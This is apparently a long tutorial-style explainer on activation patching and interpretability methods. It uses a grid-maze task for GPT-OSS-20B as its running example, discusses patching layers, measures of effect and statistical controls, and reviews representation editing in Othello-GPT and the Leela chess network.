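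The pair of grids above cannot distinguish a site that encodes the goal's location from one that encodes only the chosen move, because patching either would make the model answer LEFT. To tell them apart, the donor's agent can be moved to row 1, column 1, with the goal still at row 3, column 1, so that the donor's best move is DOWN. Patching a site that encodes only the goal's location should still produce LEFT, the direction from the recipient's agent to the donor's goal, while patching a site that encodes the move should produce DOWN. However, the two prompts now differ in the agent's position as well as the goal's, so the patch may also bring in information about the donor's agent.

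*Look Before You Leap* (2023) found both kinds of result at a single token. Each prompt contained a text and a question about it, and the donor and recipient prompts differed in both. In Pythia-2.8B, patching the last token before layer 13 left the recipient's answer unchanged, while patching it after layer 27 made the model give the donor's answer. Patching it at layers in between made the model answer the donor's question using the recipient's text. The last token apparently carried the question first and the answer later, so a successful patch at one layer does not show what that token encodes at another.

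Causal tracing followed in 2022. Meng and colleagues ran a model on one prompt, ran it again with random noise added to the initial vectors, and restored activations from the first run to see which ones brought back the original answer. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, advise against the name "causal tracing" because people now use it for other kinds of patching. They recommend using two real prompts instead of adding noise, which has become common practice.

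### Zeros, averages and noise

A simpler alternative is ablation, in which researchers overwrite an activation with zeros. But the vector at the G's token encodes more than the goal's location. It may also encode that the token is part of a grid, or which row it is in, and the model may need that information to process the other cells. If the answer changes after ablation, the loss of any of this information could be the reason.

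Researchers choose what to change by choosing the donor run. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre locates activations that carry the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the original locates those that carry the language. Whatever the two prompts share stays the same. An experiment that moves the goal therefore can't find the parts of the network that recognise a grid, because both prompts contain a grid with one agent and one goal.

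Researchers can also replace an activation with its average over many inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda consider this slightly more principled than using zeros, since zero has no special meaning in most activations. For a cell's token, however, the average over many grids would mix walls, open cells and goals. Neither zeros nor averages specify a new location, so researchers can predict only that RIGHT becomes less likely. With a donor, they can predict LEFT. But a model that the patch merely confused might pick one of the three other moves at random and go LEFT a third of the time, so researchers need to test many pairs.

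Meng and colleagues' method uses noise to corrupt the recipient's input, not to replace the activations under test, so researchers need no second prompt. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, with slightly less noise than in the original work, the model can still give the right answer, in which case there is nothing to restore.

Donor activations can cause problems too, because the network computed them in a different context. Heimersheim and Nanda expect them to push the model less far from its normal states than ablation does, but still to disturb it. *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It* (2026) includes a control with shuffled donors. A similar control in the grid world could take donor activations from an unrelated maze. If those redirected the agent just as often, the original effect would have little to do with the goal's new location.

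### Restoring and corrupting

Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish two directions of patching between a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour of interest, and a prompt corrupted so that it doesn't. Restoring, or denoising, copies clean activations into the corrupted run to test which are enough to bring the behaviour back. Corrupting, or noising, replaces activations in the clean run with corrupted ones to test which clean activations the behaviour needs.

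Restoring and corrupting tokens can give different results. Suppose the model needs the goal's location from one token and the layout of the walls from another, and the corrupted prompt has neither. Restoring only one of these tokens doesn't bring back the behaviour, while corrupting either one breaks it. Now suppose two tokens each hold the goal's location and the model needs only one of them. Restoring either one brings back the behaviour, but corrupting only one has no effect, so a researcher who tried only corrupting them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither token mattered.

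With a moved goal, both prompts are ordinary mazes that the model can solve, and neither is corrupted. A single patch therefore tests both whether the recipient's activation was necessary for RIGHT and whether the donor's is sufficient for LEFT. If the model holds two redundant copies of the goal, patching one leaves two copies that disagree, rather than one intact and one damaged. Simple rules about what is necessary or sufficient don't predict which copy will determine the move.

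The two directions of patching would test different things if researchers instead replaced the G with an open cell, leaving the corrupted prompt with no goal and no best move. Copying activations from the complete grid's run into the corrupted run would test whether they can supply a goal. Copying the other way would test whether the agent can still head for its goal without the original activations.

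### Which layers to patch

Patching a single layer is simplest, but patching the goal's token can come too late, because other tokens may already have copied the old location. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, observed this movement of information in three language models, including GPT-OSS-20B. One prompt read "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and the other replaced "linguist" with "actor". Patching the token for that word changed the model's answer in early layers, but in late layers they had to patch the last token instead.

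Curth and colleagues reason that if patching the changed token still works at some layer, then either the information has not yet left that token or attention copies it directly from there to the last token in a later layer. If patching the last token already works before the final layer, all the information it needs from the changed token has arrived. A patch at the last token can fail if it is applied at too early a layer, because later heads may attend to the unpatched G and bring the old location back. There may be layers where neither patch works, for example when the information is on tokens between the two.

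Researchers can avoid patching too early by replacing the activations at one layer and all later ones. Chowdhury, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1-8B*, did this so that later layers could not suppress what they had inserted. Their donor was a sequence of numbers with a repeating pattern of differences, and their recipient repeated the number 100. They checked whether patching raised the probability of 100 plus the next difference in the donor's pattern. They saw a clear effect when they patched the token carrying that difference from layer 14 onwards, while also patching the last token's queries so that it attended to the right place. But this approach cannot undo copies that the network made before the first patched layer.

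Patching a window of layers, such as 8 to 16, has both limitations. Heads in those layers read the donor's vectors, but copies made before layer 8 remain, and after layer 16 the token takes in information from the recipient's context again. Comparing windows can help to find when the copying happens. Patching every layer removes both limitations but makes some results certain in advance.

### Patches that must succeed

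Let D be the set of token positions where the two prompts differ, here the positions of cell symbols 23 and 27. If the researchers patch every position in D at every layer from 0 to 24, the patched run is identical to the donor run, as one can prove by induction.

At layer 0, each vector depends only on the token and perhaps its position. The vectors in D come from the donor, and all the other tokens are the same in both prompts, so patched(i, 0) = donor(i, 0) for every i. Assume that the patched and donor runs agree at layer l−1 for every token. At layer l, the vectors in D agree because the researchers overwrite them. Every other token computes its new vector from its own previous vector and those of earlier tokens. These inputs and the weights are the same in both runs, so the new vectors are too. The runs therefore match at every layer.

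The last token's final vector determines the probabilities of the next token, so those probabilities also match between the two runs. If the model always picks the most likely token, or both runs use the same random numbers, it writes the same next token in both. That token starts with the same vector and attends to the same earlier vectors, so the same reasoning applies to each later token until the answer is complete.

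The model must therefore answer LEFT, since the researchers have already checked that it does so on the donor grid. The replacements at layers 1 to 24 are redundant. Curth and colleagues point out that patching the initial vector of the changed token would restore the original prediction perfectly, and the same holds here for both changed cells. Patching these cells at every layer is equivalent to giving the model the other prompt. Its success shows that the output depends on the input, which the researchers already knew because the model had solved both mazes. Patching the whole grid at every layer must also succeed, because the grid includes the two changed cells.

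The guarantee holds only if the researchers patch the initial vectors as well as the layer outputs, include every changed token, and use prompts that are otherwise identical. If they leave out the initial vectors, heads in the first layer still read the old symbols and can pass them on, so the two runs may not match exactly. When any of these conditions is not met, the experiment can fail, so a success is more informative. Patching all layers is still a useful check on the code, since a failure when the conditions are met would indicate a bug.

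Patching the last token before the answer at every layer is certain to work for a different reason. The network computes the next token from this token's final vector alone, so replacing that vector with the donor's makes the network predict the donor's next token, whatever the other activations are. A donor prompt that said "Reply with the word LEFT" and contained no grid would work just as well. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) found strong effects from patching this position, whichever type of token supplied the activation, and attributed them to the position's sensitivity.

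This guarantee covers only the token immediately before the move. Arghal and colleagues ask GPT-OSS-20B for its move as a JSON object, so an opening brace and the word "action" come before the move. The template tokens right after the reasoning come even earlier, so patching them does not determine the move.

### Keeping or regenerating the reasoning

GPT-OSS-20B generates reasoning text between the grid and the answer, and this text will differ between the two grids. The researchers must therefore decide which text follows the patched prompt in the recipient run.

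Experimenters can let the model write new reasoning after the patch. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, did this with the Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without reasoning first. For prompts where the model followed an instruction in only one mode, Senthil Kumar copied the prompt activations from the successful run into the failed one, usually the output of one attention or MLP part at a time. The model then generated its whole response again. When reasoning had caused the failure, typically on exact requirements such as using no commas, at least one patch repaired it in 52% of cases. When answering without reasoning had caused the failure, typically on requirements such as a total word count, at least one patch repaired it in 31% of cases. Senthil Kumar suggests that some of the benefit of reasoning arises while the model writes, so patching the prompt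 cannot supply it.

If the model generates new text by sampling tokens at random, it may reason differently and change its move even without a patch. Senthil Kumar avoided this by always taking the most likely token. Researchers who sample at random need to repeat the unpatched run to find out how often the move changes without a patch.

The alternative is to keep the old text. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, gave a model the same response after each of two prompts and compared its predictions at every token. Since the response was the same, any difference had to come from the prompt. One prompt included a user's opinion that the author of a story was in the wrong. Patching both the question and filler tokens, such as line breaks and punctuation, removed 16.2% of the difference in predictions in one model and 19.3%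 in another, several times as much as patching the same number of random tokens.

For a moved goal, the old text is a more serious problem, because it may state that the goal is two cells to the right. If the researchers patch the changed cells at every layer but keep this text, then by the induction argument the result is the same as running the model on the donor's grid followed by the recipient's reasoning. The model may well still answer RIGHT. In mediation analysis, the reasoning is a mediator, and keeping it removes the part of the goal's effect that passes through the text. Little effect may remain, since Arghal and colleagues report that the probability of the chosen action approaches 1 once the model has reasoned.

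They do not say whether they kept or regenerated the model's reasoning when they patched the activations, which affects how to interpret a failed patch. If a patch to the prompt fails with the old reasoning in place, the model may have followed that text. If the patch fails after the model writes new reasoning, this is better evidence that the patched activations were not enough to redirect the model.

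Researchers can also patch the reasoning tokens, but only if the two texts align. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) uses an object-comparison task designed so that the prompts and generated text can be aligned. Free-form texts about two different mazes would rarely align. One could instead have the model write the goal's coordinates in a fixed format before it answers, so that each coordinate occupies the same token position in both runs.

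## How is the effect on the model's prediction measured?

In the pair of grids above, the model answers RIGHT in the recipient run and LEFT in the donor run. Researchers score a patch with several measures, which can give conflicting results for the same patch. Checking only whether the answer changes is not enough, because a patch can move the model partway towards LEFT without changing its answer, or change the answer merely by damaging the model.

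All of them start from the logits, the scores that the network assigns to each possible next token. If z(m) is the logit of move m, its probability among the four moves is

```
p(m) = exp(z(m)) / sum over all four moves k of exp(z(k))
```

Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only differences between logits matter. Here is an invented example in which a patch shifts the logits but RIGHT stays on top:

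| Move | Recipient, unpatched | Recipient, patched | Donor |
|---|---|---|---|
| RIGHT | 8 (99.78%) | 7 (97.73%) | 0 (0.03%) |
| LEFT | 0 (0.03%) | 3 (1.79%) | 8 (99.78%) |
| UP | 1 (0.09%) | 1 (0.24%) | 1 (0.09%) |
| DOWN | 1 (0.09%) | 1 (0.24%) | 1 (0.09%) |

In the formulas below, R is the unpatched recipient run, P is the patched run, and D is the donor run. The old move o is RIGHT, and the target move t is LEFT. Logarithms are natural.

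| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any flip | 1 if the top move in P is not o, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Target flip | 1 if the top move in P is t, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Change in probability | p_P(t) − p_R(t) | 0.018 |
| Change in logit difference | LD_P − LD_R, where LD = z(t) − z(o) | 4 |
| Log-odds reduction | L_R − L_P, where L = ln[p(o) / (1 − p(o))] | 2.4 |
| Normalised recovery | (LD_P − LD_R) / (LD_D − LD_R) | 0.25 |
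| KL divergence | KL(R, P) = sum over m of p_R(m) ln[p_R(m) / p_P(m)] | 0.018 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | ½ KL(R, M) + ½ KL(P, M), where M is the average of R and P | 0.006 |

Depending on the measure, the patch did nothing, did almost nothing, or took the model a quarter of the way to the donor's answer.

### Flips

If a patch is scored by how often it changes the model's answer, merely disrupting the model counts as success. Okcu and colleagues replaced GPT-OSS-20B's activations at the last 12 reasoning tokens with those from a donor run. At the best layer, this changed the answer in 25.0% of pairs and changed it to the donor's move in 20.8%. Skipping one attention or MLP part changed the answer in up to 29.2% of cases, so by this measure, removing part of the network looks more effective than supplying the donor's information.

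Target flips can also be accidental, because a patch may disrupt the model and lead it to pick the target by chance. GPT-OSS-20B favors some moves over others. When Okcu and colleagues made it answer before any reasoning, it gave RIGHT an average probability of 0.66 in decisions that later ended in RIGHT. In decisions that ended in UP or DOWN, it gave the eventual move only 0.14. If a patch made the model revert to this bias toward RIGHT, it would produce target flips whenever the donor's move was RIGHT. Patching every pair in both directions helps to expose this.

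Counting flips also misses effects too small to change the model's answer. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that many components usually contribute to an answer. With a yes-or-no measure, it may look as if none of them matters, or as if only the one that happens to flip the answer does.

### Probabilities and logits

Probability is a graded measure, but the same change in logits can have a large or small effect on it. In the example, closing half of the eight-logit gap between RIGHT and LEFT raises the probability of LEFT from 0.03% to 1.8%. If a second patch closed the other half, leaving both moves with a logit of 5, LEFT would rise to 49%. Two tokens that each contributed four logits would therefore look almost useless when patched separately and very effective when patched together, even though their effects on the logits add up.

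Zhang and Nanda (2023) saw joint effects of this sort in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. When they patched windows of adjacent MLP layers in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect on probability was 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the single-layer effects. The curvature of the probability function may explain part of this gap, but not all of it, since they typically found a gap of at least 20% whichever measure they used.

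Probability also can't fall below zero. LEFT starts at 0.03%, so a patch that makes LEFT less likely can lower its probability by at most 0.03 percentage points. Zhang and Nanda found this problem in GPT-2 small with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. Two attention heads are known to make the right name less likely. When the corrupted prompt left the right name with a probability of 3%, they could identify only one of these heads using probability, but both using logit difference. When a stronger corruption lowered the starting probability to 0.05%, they could identify neither using probability.

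The choice of measure can change where an effect seems to be, which matters when trying to find which token holds a location. On prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", Zhang and Nanda compared the last token of the landmark's name with the middle ones. The last token's total effect was 4.33 times that of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

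When measures disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit difference the most. The logits are nearly a linear function of the residual stream's final value, so a given contribution from an attention head or MLP shifts the logit difference by about the same amount whatever its starting value. Components that raise the logits of all four moves equally, such as one that responds whenever a move comes next, also don't affect the logit difference.

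The logit difference can improve just because RIGHT's logit falls. Suppose a patch damaged the final vector so badly that all four logits became equal. The logit difference would go from −8 to 0, twice the shift in the example, and the log-odds reduction would be 7.2. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking each answer's own logit or log-probability. Here LEFT's probability alone would not reveal the damage, because it would rise from 0.03% to 25%. The damage would show in UP and DOWN, which would also rise to 25%. In the example, LEFT's logit rose by three and theirs did not rise.

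Log-odds reduction does not use a target, so it is best for measuring how far a patch weakened the old answer. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* uses a similar measure, the fall in the old answer's probability divided by its probability after the patch. A fall from 0.90 to 0.05 scores 17, while the score in the example is 0.02. The measure has no upper limit, so a few large effects can dominate an average.

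### Recovery scores

Normalised recovery is 0 if the patch leaves the logit difference unchanged and 1 if it reaches the donor run's value. It can be negative or exceed 1. Papers normalise in different ways, so their percentages may not be comparable. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) reports the fractional decrease in logit difference, which is the decrease divided by the old answer's original lead. By this measure, the patch in the example scores 4/8, or 50%, instead of 25%. The paper prefers this graded score to the share of flipped answers. In its model, the right name's logit is on average 3.5 higher than its rival's, which makes the right name about 33 times as probable, and a patch has to close that whole gap before the answer flips.

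Recovery scores need pairs on which the model's own answer changes. If the model answered RIGHT on both grids, the old and target moves would be the same, and the score would be 0/0. If the moves are instead defined by the correct answers, a model that hardly reacts to the moved goal still has nearly the same logit difference in both runs, so the score divides by a number close to zero and magnifies noise. Curth and colleagues therefore required the model's two answers to differ, although for some models and story lengths that left fewer than the 30 stories they wanted. The resulting scores describe only the cases where the model responded to the change.

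Even then, a single outlier can distort the average score. Suppose a patch shifts one pair by 4 logits out of a possible 16, and another by 1 out of a possible 0.5. The scores are 25% and 200%, which average 112.5%. Dividing the total shift by the total possible shift gives 30%. *A Implies B* (2024), a study of logical reasoning in language models, avoids such outliers by averaging its baseline logit differences over all prompts. Curth and colleagues score each pair separately and set negative scores to zero, which biases averages upwards. For example, a useless patch that scored 0.1 on half the pairs and −0.1 on the rest would average 0.05 instead of 0.

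### Divergence between whole distributions

KL divergence compares all the probabilities at once. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical, and their order matters because the log ratios of the probabilities are weighted by the first distribution. In the example, KL(R, P) is only 0.018, because R puts nearly all its weight on RIGHT, whose probability the patch barely changes. Zhang and Nanda instead measure how much closer the patch brings the model's prediction to that of the run that supplied the activations. In the example, this is KL(D, R) − KL(D, P) = 7.98 − 4.01 = 3.97, because D puts its weight on LEFT, whose probability the patch increases 53-fold.

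Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and cannot exceed ln 2, about 0.69, so its values are easier to compare across pairs. Like KL(R, P), it measures how much the output changed but not in which direction, so a patch that shifted the prediction toward UP could score as highly as one that shifted it toward LEFT.

Researchers also have to choose whether to compute the divergence over the whole vocabulary or only the four moves. A divergence over the whole vocabulary includes irrelevant changes, for example in punctuation, but restricting it to the four moves misses cases where a patch makes the model stop giving moves at all.

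### Saturation and forced answers

After reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B usually gives its chosen move a probability close to 1, so a patch must change the logits a lot to flip the answer. If the chosen move has a probability of 0.35 and the other three share the rest equally, it leads each of them by only 0.5 logits. At 0.92 it leads by 3.5 logits, and in the example RIGHT leads LEFT by 8. A patch that reduces the lead by 4 logits would flip the answer in the first two cases but not the third. In this third case, called saturation, the model's information about the goal may affect the logits, but the lead is too large for the answer to change.

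Okcu and colleagues found the same dependence on confidence when they edited the text. They interrupted the model's reasoning and added a sentence stating that its second-choice move was correct. The model switched to that move every time if the move it would otherwise have made had a probability below 0.7 when they interrupted, but only 62.5% of the time if that probability was 0.95 or more. Because the edit was the same in both cases, a low flip rate among confident decisions doesn't necessarily mean that the edit had no effect.

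A logit difference can reveal shifts that flips miss. The other remedy is to measure before the model is certain. Okcu and colleagues cut the reasoning off partway, appended a fixed text that forces an answer, and read the logits of the four moves. They did this at up to 80 points per decision, usually 20 tokens apart. The average probability of the move the model eventually chose rose from 0.35 in the first tenth of the reasoning to 0.92 in the last quarter. It rose by the same amount when they used only points before the text first mentioned a candidate move, so measuring before such mentions does not prevent saturation. In the median decision, the preferred move stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning.

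Researchers would use forced answers in a patching experiment by cutting the recipient's reasoning at the same point with and without the patch and comparing the two sets of logits. Because they read the logits directly, random sampling of the answer adds no noise. Cutting early also leaves less of the recipient's old text that could contradict the patch.

A patched answer should be compared with an unpatched one from the same point in the reasoning, because the preferred move often changes without a patch. In the first tenth of the reasoning, it changed between consecutive measuring points 13.3% of the time. A forced answer may also differ from the one the model would eventually have reached. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 0.9, the preference switched again later in 8.9% of cases. An early flip shows that the patch affected the model's preference at that point, but further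 reasoning might reverse it.

### Answers of several tokens

Okcu and colleagues could read one logit for each move, but many answers take several tokens. A model giving the goal's coordinates, for instance, would write the row and the column separately. The probability of the whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so the answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. The difference between two answers' log-probabilities can then be used in place of the logit difference. This works best when both answers have the same number of tokens, because each extra token usually lowers the sum.

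Divergences extend to several tokens in two ways, which Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, set out for a study of how a small model adds numbers:

```
next-token = sum over i of KL between the unpatched and patched
             predictions of token i, given the correct earlier tokens
joint      = KL between the unpatched and patched probabilities
             of the entire answer
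```

The next-token version takes little compute because researchers supply the correct answer and compare the predictions at each step. The joint version averages over every answer the unpatched model might write, which soon requires too much compute to do exactly. If the unpatched model is certain to write the correct answer, the two versions are equal.

Supplying the earlier tokens can hide part of an effect. Suppose the recipient's goal is at row 2, column 5 and the donor's is at row 3, column 1. If researchers supply "2" as the row, the patched model may continue with "5" because that fits the row it was given, even though it would have written "3" and then "1" on its own. The change would then appear only in the score for the row.

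Researchers can instead let the model write its whole answer and check it. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* did this for school arithmetic problems. It copied single activations from a run with written reasoning into a run that had to answer directly, then checked the last number in the output. For Llama 3.1 8B, at least one patch produced the correct answer in 99.5% of problems. But each problem allowed many patches, one for each reasoning token at each of about half the layers. If 100 independent patches each had a 5% chance of working by luck, at least one would work 99.4% of the time. Reporting the result for the best of several layers can also overstate the effect, though less severely. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the layer on one set of pairs and measuring the effect on another.

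### Controls

Okcu and colleagues combined a prompt with reasoning text from another decision. Near the end of the reasoning, the model gave the move supported by the borrowed text in 68.9% of pairs where the prompt and text supported different moves. In control pairs, where both supported the same move, the model gave that move 98.5% of the time, so inserting text rarely disrupted its choice. Researchers can use graded measures to check whether the shared move's lead shrinks even when it remains the top choice.

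A second control replaces the donor's information with a random edit of equal size. Okcu and colleagues edited the activations by adding a direction associated with a particular move, and the answer changed to that move in 3.6% of cases. The answer changed to that move just as often when they added a random direction of the same length, so there was no sign that the chosen direction had a specific effect.

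The arithmetic study kept the length of each donor activation but rotated it away from its original direction. Of about 65,000 patches that had worked, 67.0% still worked when the cosine similarity to the original was 0.5, and 20.7% still worked when the direction was random. The content of the activation mattered, but about a fifth of the successes did not depend on it.

"Equal size" can mean two things, however. Matching the length of the whole activation is too harsh when donor and recipient are nearly the same. If they differ by a tenth of their length, a random vector of the same length lies about 14 times as far from the recipient's activation as the donor's does. For a moved goal, a fairer control matches the size of the change:

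```
control(i, l) = recipient(i, l)
                + length of [donor(i, l) - recipient(i, l)] × random unit vector
```

Beating this control is still a fairly low bar, because a random direction may be one that later layers hardly read.

### Intervals and zero counts

Patching results from the same maze tend to resemble one another, so treating every run as independent makes an estimate look more precise than it is. Okcu and colleagues had 98,310 forced answers, but these came from only 95 trajectories, each a series of moves through the maze. They calculated a 95% interval by repeatedly drawing whole trajectories at random, with replacement, and recomputing the result each time. The spread of these results reflects differences between trajectories but not between mazes, because all the trajectories used the same layout.

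Resampling fails completely if no answer ever flips, because every new sample contains only zeros and the interval runs from 0 to 0. But zero flips do not prove that the true rate is zero. Suppose researchers patch 456 independent runs, the number in an experiment described later, and see no flips. If the true flip rate is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)^456. The largest rate that would still give zero flips at least 5% of the time satisfies

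```
(1 - r)^456 = 0.05
r = 1 - 0.05^(1/456) ≈ 0.0065
```

So with 95% confidence the rate is below about 0.7%. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of runs.

The bound is weaker if runs share grids. If the 456 runs consisted of 12 patches on each of 38 grids, and all the patches on a grid succeeded or failed together, there would be only 38 independent results, and the bound would rise to 7.6%. The correct bound would probably lie between this and the bound for independent runs, but the data could not show where, because 456 identical outcomes contain no information about how strongly runs on the same grid are correlated.

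The bound also applies to the average flip rate across everything the researchers patched. If they divided 456 independent runs equally among four sites, each site would have 114 runs, and the flip rate at any one site could be as high as 2.6%. In saturated runs, even if the flip rate were exactly zero, patching could still have shifted the prediction several logits towards the donor's move.

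## Can board and maze positions be changed at known tokens?

Researchers had edited smaller transformers' representations of boards and mazes before anyone patched a moved goal in GPT-OSS-20B. Each transformer did only one kind of task, and the researchers could work out in advance which tokens to edit. They made most of the edits without a donor run, by pushing an activation along a direction that a probe or similar tool had linked to a fact, such as "the disc on E6 is black".

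### Flipping discs in Othello

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an 8-layer transformer called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its input was a list of moves, one token per move, without the board or the rules, yet its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

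An MLP probe on the latest move's token could recover the whole board, with errors on only 1.7% of squares at the best layer. To find out whether the model used this information, Li and colleagues picked one disc, say a white one on E6, and changed the activation until the probe classified it as black:

```
new activation = activation - α × gradient of the probe's error,
                 measured against the edited board
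```

The edit reverses the training of a probe by holding the probe fixed and changing the activation. "Emergent World Representations" edited the activation only at the latest move's token, starting at layer 4 and repeating the edit at every later layer. If the edited board allowed N legal moves, the paper took the model's N most probable moves and counted the illegal moves among them plus the legal moves missing from them.

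With the edits, the model averaged 0.12 errors over 1,000 test cases, compared with 2.68 for the unedited model scored against the same edited boards. On another 1,000 boards, which no legal game can reach, the edits reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. Each illegal move in the top N counts as two errors because it displaces a legal one, so an average of 0.12 means the predictions matched the edited board exactly in at least 94% of the first 1,000 cases. The result for unreachable boards makes it unlikely that the edits merely triggered moves the model had memorised from similar games.

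The researchers repeated the edit because a single edit often didn't last. In one example, they flipped the disc on C4 after layer 5, and the next layer flipped it back. The earlier moves' tokens still carried information about the original game, and the later layers could attend to them. After further edits, the disc stayed flipped.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that the model linearly encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. A linear probe reached 99.6% accuracy with the labels mine, yours and empty, compared with 75.0% for black, white and empty. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turns but "yours" on White's, so it pushes the activation in opposite directions on alternate turns, and no single direction stands for "black". A year earlier, Li and colleagues had thought that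 the encoding was non-linear, because their linear probes, which used the black, white and empty labels, got at least 20% of squares wrong.

The edit then became a single addition at each layer:

```
new activation = activation + α × direction for (square, new state)
```

| Edit to one square | No edit | Gradient edit | Vector addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc's colour | 2.72 errors | 0.12 | 0.10 |
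| Erase a disc | 2.73 errors | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The simpler method worked at least as well. Nanda and colleagues still had to edit enough layers for it to work, and they suggest two possible reasons. Information that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream may remain available to later layers, or the later layers may actively undo the edit.

Baldwin's *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* suggests that editing a single layer can be enough if the edit is strong. Baldwin retrained the model on 5 million games and, in one example, flipped two discs at layer 4 only. The predictions matched the new board almost perfectly. This matters because an edit at layer 4 has to pass through the model's computation of legal moves, while an edit that continues to the final layer can change the move scores almost directly.

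Baldwin also replaced the entire activation at the last token with one calculated from a desired board, using the inverse of the probe's matrix. In roughly 28,000 tests, this worked best after layers 4 and 5, although probes were most accurate at layer 6. When the replacement came too early, attention to the earlier moves mostly restored the original board, and when it came too late, it erased what the model had already computed about the legal moves.

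Flipping a single square could also affect others. When Baldwin flipped A1, the probe's reading of B2 flipped too, because the directions for the two squares overlapped. The model then gave a low probability to B4, a move that should have stayed legal.

Depth also matters. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* repeated the edits on smaller Othello models.

This 2023 paper found that probes could decode the board from a one-layer model about as well as after the first layer of the full model, but editing the board representation did not change the moves accordingly. The one-layer model probably had no computation left to turn the edited board into legal moves. In a model with four layers and one attention head per layer, the edits worked about as well as in the full model.

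In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each model on two games at once. In one variant, a move deletes the trapped discs instead of flipping them, so the same list of moves leads to a different board. Directions from a probe trained on the standard game could be used to edit the model's representation of the variant's board almost as well as directions from a probe trained on the variant, even though the two sets were only moderately similar (average cosine similarity about 0.67).

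In another experiment, the second game had the same rules but a scrambled vocabulary, so that a different token stood for each square. The two games' directions looked unrelated, with a similarity of 0.03, but a single rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions aligned in the same way. When Chawla and colleagues rotated the activations at any one layer except the last while the model processed a standard game, the model predicted the right moves in the scrambled vocabulary almost perfectly. The model had learned a common layout of the board that did not depend on which token stood for which square.

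### Future moves in chess

Othello-GPT stores the whole board at one token, but the chess network Leela has a token for each square, so researchers can patch one square at a time. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* used such patches to test whether the network considers future moves before choosing the next one. The researchers ran Leela without its usual search program, so any look-ahead had to happen inside the network.

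The experiments used 22,500 puzzles that Leela solves and a much weaker network does not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White moves a rook to h4 for checkmate. If Leela works out this checkmate before moving the knight, the token for h4 may hold information about it.

For each puzzle, the researchers generated a few hundred donor boards by adding or removing a pawn, or by moving another piece. They kept those where Leela gave the original best move a probability below 10% but the weak network's assessment of that move hardly dropped. They then chose the one that changed the weak network's predictions least, to exclude changes that matter for obvious reasons, such as a new pawn attacking g6. Finally, they copied the donor's activation at one square and one layer into the run on the original puzzle, and measured how far the log-odds of the correct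 move fell.

In the early layers, patching the square where the boards differed had the largest effect. In the middle layers, the third move's target square became important, and in the last layers the first move's target square dominated. At layer 10, patching the third move's target lowered the log-odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55.

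An attention head in layer 12 often copies information from the third move's target square to the first move's. Setting the attention weight between these squares to zero lowered the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. This usually lowered the log-odds more than zeroing the head's 4,095 other weights together.

These results are good evidence that Leela uses information stored at the third move's target, but they do not show that patching can make Leela play a chosen move. The donor boards made the correct move worse, but the researchers did not specify which move Leela should play instead. A closer test of moving the goal would use a donor board where the checkmate happens on a different square, and check whether patching makes Leela play the first move that leads there.

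The choice of puzzles also affects the result. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because it captures a sacrificed piece. The effects were weaker in the rest. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) therefore grouped puzzles by which moves share a target square. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the reply captured the piece that had just moved. When all three moves landed on different squares, no single head had a strong effect when patched. In longer puzzles, patching the fifth move's target also had an effect, which was strong in some groups and barely visible in others.

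Cruz came closer to steering Leela in puzzles with two good continuations, each with a probability of about one half. Patching the target of the third move in one continuation often made Leela more likely to play the first move of the other. If the network compares the two lines, the patch should shift it toward the other line in this way. However, these puzzles have only two main candidates, so damaging one tends to make the other more likely.

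Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that information about future moves can affect Leela's output without determining it. They applied the network's output stage to activations from earlier layers to see which move each layer would produce. In many puzzles, an intermediate layer produced the correct move but the final layer did not. They repeated the patching and probing on 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles". The third move's target again had an unusually large effect on the correct move's log-odds, even though Leela played a different move.

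Most forgotten puzzles required a sacrifice, but Leela usually played a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the last layers bias Leela toward safe moves, which works in most positions but not in these. They added a direction to the activations at layer 13 that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 more with the same edit and failed 129 that it had solved before, while adding random directions helped much less.

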